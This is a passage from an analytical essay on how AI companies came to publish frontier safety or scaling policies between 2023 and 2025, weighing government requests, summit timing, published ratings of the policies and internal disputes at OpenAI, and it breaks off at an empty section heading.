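The government's announcements date the request to September but don't give the day. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) also dates it to September. Anthropic had replied by 5 October, the date of the letter mentioned in its *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023).

Donelan made a statement to Parliament on 19 September, the day Anthropic published its RSP. She said that formal talks with countries and AI companies had begun on 4 September, and that one aim of the summit was to discuss what individual companies should do about safety (UK Parliament, 2023). She mentioned neither the request nor Anthropic's policy. The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, first published on 25 September, doesn't mention the request either. These omissions are only weak evidence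 that the request hadn't been sent, because ministers don't announce every letter they send. It could have reached Anthropic up to 18 days before the RSP was published, or up to 11 days afterwards.

The request came too late to have started Anthropic's work, even if it was sent on the earliest of those dates. Dario Amodei had been drafting the policy for about three months, so a letter in early September could only have sped up the last few weeks. The summit is harder to rule out as a cause, because Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had announced it in early June, shortly before Amodei probably started drafting.

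Ministers later described the request as a success. In UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they said Britain had encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies, and they named seven that had done so. For Anthropic, the claim can only refer to the answers it sent in October, because its RSP was already public.

### Seven answers and one policy

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six of the companies' answers with the government's guide, leaving out Inflection's. Fifteen people gave each company up to two points for each of 42 recommended practices. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. This was a quick review of what companies had written, so a high score doesn't show that a company was careful in practice.

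The reviewers also found that only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. The companies had produced seven documents within two months of the request, but no new scaling policy, which officials had put at the top of their list. A few weeks was probably too little time to write one, given how long Anthropic had taken. Still, the companies did roughly the least that would satisfy the request, as would be expected if executives were responding directly to outsiders.

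OpenAI instead promised a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" that would cover tests for dangerous abilities, a range of protective actions, and a structure for overseeing development. OpenAI said it avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without much increase in scale. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had not yet said whether the policy would include thresholds set in advance, extra safeguards at each threshold, or preparations to pause.

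OpenAI took another seven weeks to settle those questions. On 6 December, Mądry told senators that the company was still developing what it now called the Preparedness Framework. Three days later, he told a conference that his team was "putting finishing touches" to it, and that the whole company had helped shape the part on how decisions would be made and enforced (Mądry 2023, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*). OpenAI published the framework on 18 December, with the risk ratings and stopping rules missing from its October answer.

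Google DeepMind gave a more detailed sketch in its answer. The company was considering a range of risk categories, each with recommended safeguards. Before training a model, staff would assign it a category by comparing its expected performance with that of similar models. During training, they would check that it was not doing much better than expected. Afterwards, they would apply the safeguards for its category, which an expert committee could relax if the evidence allowed. Google DeepMind described this as one approach it was "exploring", and published its framework 203 days later.

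Microsoft referred officials to OpenAI's unfinished policy, but also described a joint Deployment Safety Board that the two companies had set up in 2021 to review models above a certain capability threshold before release. Microsoft stressed that this was "well ahead of regulation or external commitments". Both companies had an interest in telling a government that they had acted early, but if the account is right, OpenAI had one element of a scaling policy when few people were paying attention.

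The board's rules fell well short of a full policy. According to OpenAI, the board dealt only with releases, not with whether to train a model. Neither company described safeguards fixed in advance for each threshold. The review was also private, so outsiders could not have noticed if the companies weakened it. OpenAI's safety advocates had therefore obtained something in a year with little public attention, and the company went much further in 2023. The interaction account predicts this pattern, although by then OpenAI also had much more capable models and could copy published designs.

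### How close were the policies to the summits?

The table gives the gap between each policy and the opening of the nearest summit. The last column shows how many days from September 2023 to February 2025 were at least that close to a summit. Those 18 months cover the first policy and all three summits.

| Company | Policy published | Nearest summit | Gap | Share of days at least as close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
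| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Bletchley, 1 November 2023 | 43 days before | 43% |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Bletchley, 1 November 2023 | 47 days after | 47% |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Seoul, 21 May 2024 | 4 days before | 5% |
| Meta | Early February 2025 | Paris, 10 February 2025 | About 7 days before | 8% |

About 47% of all days were within 47 days of a summit, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's dates are unremarkable. If all four companies had picked their dates at random, all four dates would have been that close to a summit about 5% of the time (0.47⁴).

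That figure depends on the period chosen. From 2023 to 2025, only 26% of days were that close to a summit, and the chance that all four policies would be that close falls to about 0.5%. The 18-month period is fairer, because nobody had a finished policy to publish in early 2023. But the figure is still weak evidence, because another reasonable-looking choice of period can change it tenfold.

Meta's date should not count as a coincidence, because Meta and other companies had promised in Seoul to publish before the Paris summit. Without Meta, the chance that the other three dates would all fall so close to a summit by luck rises to 10%. OpenAI's date also comes after the nearest summit, whereas people normally finish work before a deadline. If only the 47 days before a summit count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind qualify but OpenAI does not, and the chance of at least two of the three qualifying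 by luck is about one in six.

The remaining company, Google DeepMind, published on a Friday, and the summit opened the following Tuesday. If three companies chose their dates at random, the chance that at least one would publish in the four days before a summit is about 6%. The day before the summit, Google DeepMind (2024) also posted its thoughts on what "this week's AI Seoul Summit" could achieve. The people planning these publications very likely had the summit in mind.

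The same exercise can't show whether hearings and other public events set the dates, because these events were so frequent. The events considered here are the open letter in March 2023, the Senate hearing and the extinction statement in May, the two rounds of White House commitments, the Bletchley summit, and the Senate forum where Mądry spoke in December. Between the letter and OpenAI's publication of its framework, 86% of days fell within three weeks of at least one of them. Anthropic published its policy a week after the second round of White House commitments, but almost any date that year would have been close to one of these events.

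OpenAI also passed up two convenient occasions to publish its policy. At Bletchley it had only a promise to show, and the document was still unfinished when Mądry addressed the senators. The board's dismissal of Sam Altman on 17 November, and his return within a week, may have delayed the work. But OpenAI could have released a rougher draft if it had badly wanted a policy for either event.

### What companies wrote about their own timing

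Companies have sometimes said that they prepared a document for a summit. OpenAI presented the October 2023 announcement of its Preparedness team as part of its contribution to the Bletchley summit. It also wrote that it had prepared *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) "ahead of the Paris AI Action Summit". Google DeepMind released a revised framework that same week, as Semafor reported in *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025).

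These statements are better evidence than any calculation about dates, but they concern an announcement, a progress report and a revision. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had scaling policies months before the Paris summit in February 2025, so the summit can't be why those policies exist. It gave the companies a reason to publish news about them when they did.

The Seoul promise went further, because it applied to companies that had no policy. Governments also helped them keep it. In November 2024, less than three months before the deadline, the AI Security Institute co-organised a conference near San Francisco for about 100 people, where companies could present draft policies and ask for criticism.

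Twenty companies made the promise, sixteen in Seoul and four later. The December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) lists twelve of them as having published policies. Three of these, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had policies when they signed, so only nine of the other seventeen had published one ten months after the deadline. Inflection, which had answered Donelan's request in 2023, is not on the list.

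An explicit deadline therefore seems to have led about half the companies that had not yet published a policy to do so. Some of the nine might have published anyway, since customers and investors could by then compare them with competitors. But Meta's policy plausibly needed outside pressure. Meta had the lowest score in the 2023 review and published its policy more than 16 months after Anthropic.

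### Could a summit fix the day without causing the policy?

A policy timed to a summit could have appeared within a few months anyway, whether the company held back a finished policy or rushed to complete a half-finished one. This is consistent with the inside-only account. So even if the Seoul summit set the date of Google DeepMind's policy, the company's safety staff might have succeeded without the summit.

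Google DeepMind's answer to the British government makes this quite likely. A team there was working on a framework by October 2023, and companies often finish projects they have assigned people to. But nobody outside the company knows whether the project would have continued through a year in which no government asked about it. It's also unclear whether the team existed before Donelan's request or the company formed it to have something to report.

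Anthropic published its policy six weeks before the Bletchley summit, which suggests it wanted to do more than look responsible there. It could have done that by publishing in late October with the others. Publishing in September gave officials time to read the policy before they finished their own guide, and Amodei later used his speech at the summit to urge others to copy it. Anthropic may therefore have chosen its date partly to influence what governments asked for, which would make the timing a response to the summit but not much of a concession to it.

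Dated drafts and approval records would show whether a company finished its policy early and waited, or rushed to meet a date. Any company of this size will have them, but outsiders have almost nothing of the kind. The exception is OpenAI, where Mądry's two appearances in December show that the company was still working on the framework about ten days before release.

### Did the government ask for what insiders had already designed?

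British officials wrote that they had gathered their recommended practices from companies, researchers and civil society, and had worked with them throughout. In its press release of 27 October, the UK Government described responsible capability scaling as something "several are already putting into action".

Paul Christiano, the main author of the idea, was also advising the government, which had just asked companies for it or was about to. In her statement on the day Anthropic published, Donelan named him as a member of the advisory board of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce. The board also included the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, so Christiano's membership alone doesn't show who suggested the question.

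With the Seoul promise, governments also asked the rest of the industry to do what the leading companies were already doing. OpenAI welcomed the promise as consistent with "steps we have already taken".

This is a serious objection to the outside-only account, at least as it applies to Anthropic, but a weaker one to the interaction account. If outside designers persuade a government to ask every large company for a scaling policy, safety staff at a company without one can cite the request, even though it repeats an idea they have supported for months. The request puts pressure on their executives wherever the idea came from. It may even be more useful to the staff than general alarm, because it favours a particular design.

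Google DeepMind's framework shows a small trace of government influence. In October 2024, members of its safety team wrote that the framework broadly follows the approach of "responsible capability scaling", which is the British government's phrase rather than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The same sentence also compares the framework to both competitors' policies (Google DeepMind, 2024), so the staff may have borrowed the term from the government and the ideas from their competitors.

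Finding out who proposed the question would require the drafts of Donelan's letter and the correspondence between her officials, the taskforce's advisers and the companies. The civil service should have kept these, and British law lets anyone request them, although officials can withhold advice to ministers and commercially sensitive material. Finding out whether anyone used the letter to win an argument at Google DeepMind or OpenAI would require the companies' internal messages from that autumn, which no such law covers.

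### Did safety advocates create the attention?

The people who wanted scaling policies also helped to alarm the public, most visibly by signing the extinction statement 16 weeks before Anthropic published its policy. If the attention they caused then helped them, some of the apparent outside pressure on the labs came from people inside the labs.

This matters for deciding who deserves credit, but it doesn't show that the attention was ineffective. A chief executive who has signed a warning about extinction will find it more awkward to reject a safety rule the following month, and staff can point out the inconsistency. Governments also see the warning and then make requests of other companies. Google DeepMind's executives had to answer Donelan's letter regardless of whether the concern behind it had started with their own colleagues.

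The objection is a bigger problem for the outside-only account. If nobody at the companies had worried about catastrophe, their leaders would not have signed the statement, and governments might have been less interested. Attention would have been the same only if the alarm had come from elsewhere, such as the Future of Life Institute's letter or independent scientists. That isn't far-fetched, since the letter appeared two months before the statement.

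Anyone could use newspaper archives to count articles about catastrophic AI risk before and after 30 May 2023, and check how many relied on warnings from company leaders. This could settle part of the question, but it would not show which warnings moved ministers to hold a summit. Cabinet papers from May and June 2023 might show that, although governments usually keep such papers closed for many years.

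### Did better models cause both?

GPT-4 may have caused the attention and the policies separately. The open letter calling for a pause appeared only days after the model's release, but people inside OpenAI had been learning what it could do for much longer. In its answer to the British government, OpenAI reported that outside testers could find information relevant to weapons faster with GPT-4 than with a search engine, in some cases saving several hours. It concluded that access to the model alone would not be enough to build such a weapon. ARC Evals tested early versions before the release and found them ineffective at copying themselves.

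Results like these give a company a reason to write a policy even without press coverage. OpenAI also wrote that it would use lessons from the Deployment Safety Board's review of GPT-4 in designing the Preparedness Framework. This links a better model directly to a scaling policy, without a summit in between.

But if GPT-4 alone had been enough to prompt the framework, OpenAI might have published it sooner. The company was already testing the model by September 2022, fifteen months before it published the framework. At first it relied on a private review of releases, and it announced the framework only after a government had asked about such a policy. However, OpenAI may have needed the time to study the results, and it had no published scaling policy to learn from until Anthropic released one.

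Better models can explain why scaling policies appeared in 2023 and not in 2019, but they can't explain why Google DeepMind published on the last working Friday before a summit. The dispute is about whether the policies would have existed at all without the attention. The best evidence would be the document that first proposed OpenAI's framework to its leaders. It would favour the view that better models caused both the attention and the policies if it cited only the GPT-4 tests, and outside pressure if it cited the summit. Microsoft wrote that staff prepare detailed records for each of the joint board's reviews, so there is probably a file on GPT-4, but outsiders have seen neither that file nor the proposal.

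## Why did companies under the same public attention adopt different policies?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI faced the same two formal requests in 2023. All six made safety promises to the White House in July and answered Michelle Donelan's questions in October. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published scaling policies by May 2024, while Amazon, Meta and Microsoft took until February 2025.

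Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the years since his group left OpenAI, at the end of 2020, had been "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. But nobody assigned people to OpenAI and Anthropic at random. His group left because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, so the departure that gave Anthropic its safety advocates also removed them from OpenAI.

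### How strict is each policy?

The earliest ratings date from October 2023, when only Anthropic had a policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues checked how well each company's answers matched the British government's recommendations, and put Anthropic first and Meta last. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants companies to stop working towards smarter-than-human AI, judged the same answers by a harsher standard in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). Its reviewers, Nate Soares and Matthew Gray, both put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, followed by Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Soares thought none of the policies was close to adequate.

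Gray noticed that Microsoft never mentioned catastrophes, whereas Google DeepMind cited help with building a bioweapon as an example of what could go wrong. But he often found little to compare in the answers. One company offered at most $15,000 for reports of flaws and another $20,000, and it was hard to say whether the difference mattered. Soares filled some gaps with what he already knew about the companies, so a reputation for caution may have raised a company's rank.

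In its December 2025 comparison, METR checked each company's policy for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, protection for model weights and conditions for halting development, and counted vague promises the same as firm ones. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta had all nine. Amazon's lacked conditions for halting development. The policy of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lacked those conditions, a schedule for testing and a commitment to draw out everything a model can do.

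The most detailed scores come from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. A policy gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 50% on one it covers with important gaps. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them with safeguards, and governance (who decides and who checks).

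Every policy is weak by this standard. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, and a company that copied the best provision from each of its competitors would reach only 51%. Anthropic's narrow lead comes entirely from governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. OpenAI averaged 33% on the other three groups, and Anthropic averaged 29%. Stelling and colleagues also warn that they assessed the presence of a commitment and not its quality, so a company could score well even if its thresholds were too high to catch a dangerous model.

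The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) averages letter grades from seven experts, who reviewed evidence up to June 2026 and could weigh it as they liked. For safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic B−, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C− and xAI D, and they did not grade Microsoft or Amazon. The institute borrowed its indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, so agreement between the two ratings is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The order below the top two also changed between editions, since the *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the previous summer, gave Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI the same D+.

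None of these ratings directly measures strictness, which is best defined here as what a company would lose if a test went badly. METR's item on halting development comes closest, but it is out of date for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had all weakened or dropped their promises to pause by mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, before its heaviest revision. All the recent ratings also describe later versions of the policies, which companies may have tightened or loosened for reasons unrelated to the events of 2023.

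### Seven companies side by side

The companies did not publish comparable figures for the size of their safety teams before 2023, so the table's second column is a judgement based on what leaders had said and whether the company had a standing team for long-term safety research. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and DeepMind's Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011. Both their companies had such teams by 2021. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2017 that people who promoted doomsday scenarios about AI were being "pretty irresponsible". Microsoft's and Amazon's responsible AI staff worked mostly on matters such as fairness and privacy.

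| Company | Safety advocates before 2023 | Formal requests in 2023 | First scaling policy | Elements found by METR (of 9) | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Grade from Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Very strong: the founders themselves | White House and Britain | September 2023 | 9 | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | Strong, though many had left for Anthropic | White House and Britain | December 2023 | 9 | 33% | C+ |
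| Google DeepMind | Strong, but under Alphabet's control | White House and Britain | May 2024 | 9 | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | Weak on catastrophic risk | White House and Britain | February 2025 | 9 | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | Weak on catastrophic risk | White House and Britain | February 2025 | 8 | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | Weak: leaders were openly sceptical | White House and Britain | February 2025 | 9 | 21% | C− |
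| xAI | Did not yet exist | Neither | February 2025 (draft) | 6 | 16% | D |

The companies also received different amounts of public attention beyond formal requests. ChatGPT made OpenAI by far the best-known of them, yet Anthropic published the first scaling policy. Meta also attracted plenty of attention, including a June 2023 letter from two senators to Zuckerberg about the leak of its language model, LLaMA, but it published no scaling policy for another 20 months. If executives had responded in proportion to public pressure, OpenAI should have published first and Meta should not have been among the last.

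The dates follow the strength of the advocates much more closely. By September 2024, a year after Anthropic's policy (the limit used earlier for "much the same time"), three of the six companies that faced both requests had policies, and these were the three with strong advocates. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so this would happen by luck 5% of the time.

That 5% makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because anyone who sorts the companies today already knows which of them adopted policies and may remember the early adopters as more worried than they were. The MIRI rankings help with this problem, because Soares and Gray made them before OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their policies. Both reviewers ranked those two companies above Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. But OpenAI had already announced that it was working on a policy, and both reviewers took that into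 account. Soares had also ranked Microsoft above Google DeepMind until Gray persuaded him otherwise.

### The same companies before 2023

All the companies compared so far were under high public attention. The comparison still lacks a company that had strong advocates when attention was low. The easiest examples to find are the same companies a few years earlier, when none of them had a scaling policy.

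In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This was a kind of stopping rule, adopted when AI drew little public attention. But it depended on a competitor's progress rather than on dangerous abilities in OpenAI's own models, and it required no tests or safeguards. In 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months because it feared misuse. In 2022, OpenAI and two smaller companies, Cohere and AI21 Labs, jointly published good practices for releasing language models, which also included no capability thresholds.

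Safety advocates could therefore win delays, private reviews and broad promises without much public attention.

| | Had a scaling policy before 2023 | Had one by September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong advocates (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Weak advocates (Microsoft, Amazon, Meta) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With these figures, the interaction formula gives 100 − 0 − 0 + 0, so the combination appears to account for everything. But the result depends heavily on the time limit. If we allow 17 months after Anthropic's policy instead of 12, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all count as adopters. The last figure in the table then becomes three of three, and the surplus falls to zero, as the outside-only account predicts.

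The "before 2023" column is also weaker evidence against the inside-only account than it appears, because the models may not have been capable enough to need thresholds. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that models in 2019 could barely produce a coherent paragraph. But he also said his group had already concluded that larger models would probably have serious implications for national security. His group could have written a scaling policy years earlier, though it would also have had to invent the tests.

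### Were the later companies just behind?

A company with no advanced model has little reason to write rules for one. This explains the timing of Amazon's policy quite well, since the company released its Nova models in December 2024 and the policy two months later. It also fits xAI, which started in 2023 and published a draft policy early enough for METR (2025) to include it in a March 2025 comparison.

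This explanation works less well for the other companies. OpenAI had the strongest model in September 2023, but Anthropic published a policy first. Meta released a model in July 2024 that it presented as a match for the best closed models, but waited another seven months to publish a policy. Microsoft was already selling access to GPT-4 when Anthropic published its policy. Soares and Gray noticed Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI, and Microsoft could reasonably have thought that OpenAI's policy covered its most capable product. Amazon sold Claude to its customers and could have thought the same about Anthropic's policy.

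Meta had a different reason to hesitate. It gave away the weights of its main models, so it could not withdraw them or add safeguards after release, and a policy that required it to keep dangerous weights secret might have forced it to abandon that practice. Gray described Meta's answers to the British government as "fighting the brief at several points". In the earlier model's terms, Meta would have given up more than OpenAI did by accepting a scaling policy, so the same attention was less likely to be enough. Differences in business may therefore explain part of what is attributed to differences in staff in the table.

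### Did they copy Anthropic?

Amodei believes that Anthropic has "often" led other companies to follow it, though he added that Anthropic sometimes follows them. Copying would explain why the policies came out one after another. But if OpenAI's executives agreed to a policy because Anthropic had one, then safety advocates at Anthropic helped bring about OpenAI's policy, and comparing the two companies would miss that part of their influence.

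The wording of the policies suggests that later companies copied from more than one source. Microsoft rates its models as low, medium, high or critical, which is OpenAI's original scale. Amazon uses the term "Critical Capability Thresholds", which is close to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Even if Anthropic's policy prompted the others, Microsoft and Amazon seem to have borrowed from the companies that came after Anthropic.

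Copying can't explain why some companies took longer, because every company could read Anthropic's policy from the day it appeared. Someone at each company still had to want to copy it, and the companies that did so quickly were the ones that already had people working on the problem. Copying is therefore closer to a version of the interaction account than a rival to it, with Anthropic's policy as the ready-made design.

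G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that is not among these seven, is the clearest example of a borrowed design. SaferAI helped write its framework. Stelling and colleagues, who disclosed that SaferAI is their organisation, gave the framework 24%, behind only Anthropic's and OpenAI's. METR, which did not help write it, found that it contained all nine elements. A company without famous safety advocates can apparently get a comparatively good policy if outside experts help write it.

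### What the Seoul deadline produced

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI all published safety policies in the month of the Seoul deadline. This supports a modest version of the outside-only account, in which specific public pressure can lead a company with few safety advocates to publish a document.

The four later adopters' documents were weaker on average, scoring 18% in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, compared with 29% for the three early adopters. Google DeepMind was an exception among the early adopters, scoring 20%, one point below Meta. Its low score comes mainly from governance, where it got 11%. On safeguards it scored 27%, ahead of Meta's 20% but just behind Microsoft's 28%. Strong advocates did not guarantee a strict policy, at least where a larger company controlled their lab.

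xAI shows how little a document can commit a company to. Its draft included specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 with cyberattack abilities above those thresholds, then left the thresholds out of the final policy the following month. Musk had warned about AI for years and signed the open letter calling for a pause, so his stated views would have put xAI among the companies with strong advocates. But the Future of Life Institute's panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. A founder's public alarm is evidently a poor substitute for staff who can object when a model crosses a line.

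Mistral, the leading French AI developer, made the Seoul promise but still had no framework in mid-2026. The panel noted that Mistral's leaders consistently played down the risks of advanced AI. Meta's leaders had also been sceptical, yet Meta published its framework on time, so leaders' scepticism does not fully explain the difference either.

### Leaving Anthropic out

Anthropic's founders needed less persuading than any other company's leaders, so Anthropic is the least useful case for testing whether public attention gave safety advocates leverage. Excluding it leaves five companies that faced both government requests. The two with strong advocates still published safety policies well before the other three, but with only five companies, chance alone would produce that order 10% of the time. OpenAI and DeepMind also published no such policies before 2023, although both had employed safety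 researchers for years.

Little evidence on strictness remains. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, compared with an average of 19% for Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The claim that advocates and attention together produce stricter policies would then depend on OpenAI alone.

Removing Anthropic weakens the inside-only account more, because Anthropic is the only company whose leaders had publicly planned capability thresholds before most of the year's hearings and summits. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such public plan until a government asked for one, and by then they could read Anthropic's policy. Their earlier dates could mean that safety staff used the request to overcome reluctant colleagues, or equally that willing executives asked for a policy and had people on hand who knew how to write it.

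## What is known of the bargaining inside the companies?

No record has come to light of anyone giving way in an internal argument over a company's scaling policy after a safety advocate cited a hearing, a headline or a summit. Such a record would be the best evidence of leverage. The public evidence is mostly one Anthropic researcher's opinion about how pressure works and a lot of material about quarrels at OpenAI.

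Evan Hubinger, a researcher who had helped draft Anthropic's scaling policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* in October 2023 that such policies "could very much live or die right now based on public support". Only Anthropic had such a policy then, but he had heard "positive signals" from other companies and thought they might follow "with sufficient pressure". He wanted campaigners for a pause in AI development to demand scaling policies instead, because companies did not know how to respond to a vague call to stop. He also expected companies to accept strict rules more readily while the rules affected only future models.

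At least one person close to the drafting believed that public attention gave safety advocates leverage, but he gave no example of anyone using it. Hubinger did not work at the companies he hoped to influence and did not name the people who had sent the signals. The signals were probably real, since OpenAI announced later that month that it was writing a policy, but they could have come from executives who needed no pressure.

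One reader of the essay worried about the opposite effect. Companies might point to their scaling policies to persuade politicians that a moratorium or licensing system was unnecessary. Safety staff would then have given executives a way to resist public pressure. The reader had heard people accuse the policies' supporters of intending this, but was not yet convinced.

### A fifth of the computing power

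OpenAI is the best place to look for bargaining, because different people there often argued for safety and for commercial interests. In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The White House's published summary of the companies' safety promises that month contained no such figure, so the idea probably came from inside OpenAI. Sutskever, who also sat on the board, seems the most likely source. But nobody has described how the team got the promise, or whether public interest in AI risk helped.

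The wording gave OpenAI a lot of freedom in how it kept its promise. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes an anonymous source who said the team never learned how the company would count the 20%. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until the summer of 2026 without breaking its promise. The words "to date" also limited the promise to a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company later had five times as much, the promised amount would be only 4% of the new total.

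Six anonymous people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. Its budget came from the company's ordinary quarterly allocation, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike, the only named witness to the shortage, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

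A team with a public promise behind it should have been able to warn managers that breaking the promise would look bad. Perhaps it did, but the anonymous sources instead emphasised the role of Sutskever, who they said was the only member of the team with enough political capital to win arguments about computing power. He stopped working at OpenAI after the board crisis of November 2023, and five sources said the team's difficulties then got worse. Another disagreed, saying the team had faced the same problem from the start.

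In either account, the team did not get the chips it was promised. Because outsiders could see the announcement but not the quarterly budget, for ten months managers could refuse the team's requests without embarrassment.

### Altman's removal and return

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in late October 2023, and nobody has said publicly who asked for it. About three weeks later, the board dismissed Sam Altman.

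Many people saw the dismissal as a fight between safety and commerce. The journalist Karen Hao, who with a colleague had interviewed ten current and former employees, described two factions to Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*. After ChatGPT's success, one faction wanted to release more products while OpenAI was the most fashionable start-up in Silicon Valley. The other saw 100 million people using the system in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways, and concluded the company should slow down. Hao later said in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* that the two sides had clashed "relentlessly and aggressively" over how quickly to build and release the technology.

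Scaling policies govern these decisions, so there was something to bargain over. But in Hao's account, the product's popularity hardened both factions' positions, and it would have done so even without hearings or open letters. It gave the commercial staff at least as good an argument as it gave the safety staff.

Hao also told Hendrix that outsiders had "absolutely no idea" why the board had acted. Better evidence came in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in California. Musk, another co-founder, accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of abandoning its charitable purpose. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

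The directors who had voted to dismiss Altman talked mainly about his honesty. Helen Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving his candour and his resistance to oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Tasha McCauley gave similar reasons, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, and added that the board doubted its control over the business when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy.

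Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that the memo ran to 52 pages and that he had discussed removing Altman with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, "for a long time". If he spent the year before the dismissal gathering evidence, he began around the time of ChatGPT's release, months before the open letter and the Senate hearing. He thought Altman's conduct was an obstacle to building advanced AI safely, but the dispute seems to have developed independently of public attention.

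### Rules that executives could get around

Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Musk's lawyers alleged, possibly about the same incident, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and told others that it did not need one.

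If Murati is right, a chief executive could get past a safety rule by citing the lawyers, without arguing that the model was safe. A staff member who wanted to enforce the rule would have needed to check with the legal department, and press coverage would have been little help. The incident also suggests that not everyone at OpenAI fit into one of two camps. Murati objected to what Altman had told her, yet Kahn's anonymous sources said she had taken part in the decisions to refuse the Superalignment team extra chips. She did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

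Shivon Zilis, a former director, said that in an earlier dispute the board had "voiced extreme concern" because OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling it (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). So directors who could dismiss the chief executive complained when public attention was still low, and apparently got little in return. The interaction account predicts this, but the directors could hardly bargain over a release they had not heard about. Zilis is also far from neutral, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

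### Who had leverage in November 2023?

For a few days that November, OpenAI got more press coverage than safety advocates could usually hope for, but the directors made almost no use of it. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" but gave no details. Murati also pressed them for a fuller justification. Khaleej Times reported that she too had serious complaints about Altman, but that she wanted him to stay and feared the company would fall apart.

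The employees had more effective leverage in their threat to resign, which helped restore Altman as chief executive soon after the board removed him. It was the most successful such threat in OpenAI's history. At one point it seemed possible that nearly all of them would move to Microsoft, which had offered Altman a job. Sutskever testified that he had signed the letter supporting Altman's return to save the company from destruction.

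The safety advocates came out of the crisis weaker. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Sutskever never returned to work. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, according to Piedmont Exedra.

Yet OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework less than four weeks after Altman's return, which would be surprising if the policy had depended on which faction was winning. OpenAI had already promised the framework to the British government, and it may have worried that dropping it in December, with reporters still writing about the crisis, would look terrible. Altman may also have wanted a framework all along. Or Aleksander Mądry's team, which was responsible for writing it, may have kept its influence when Sutskever lost his. Nobody has published the internal discussions that could show which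 explanation is right.

### Two complaints in one week

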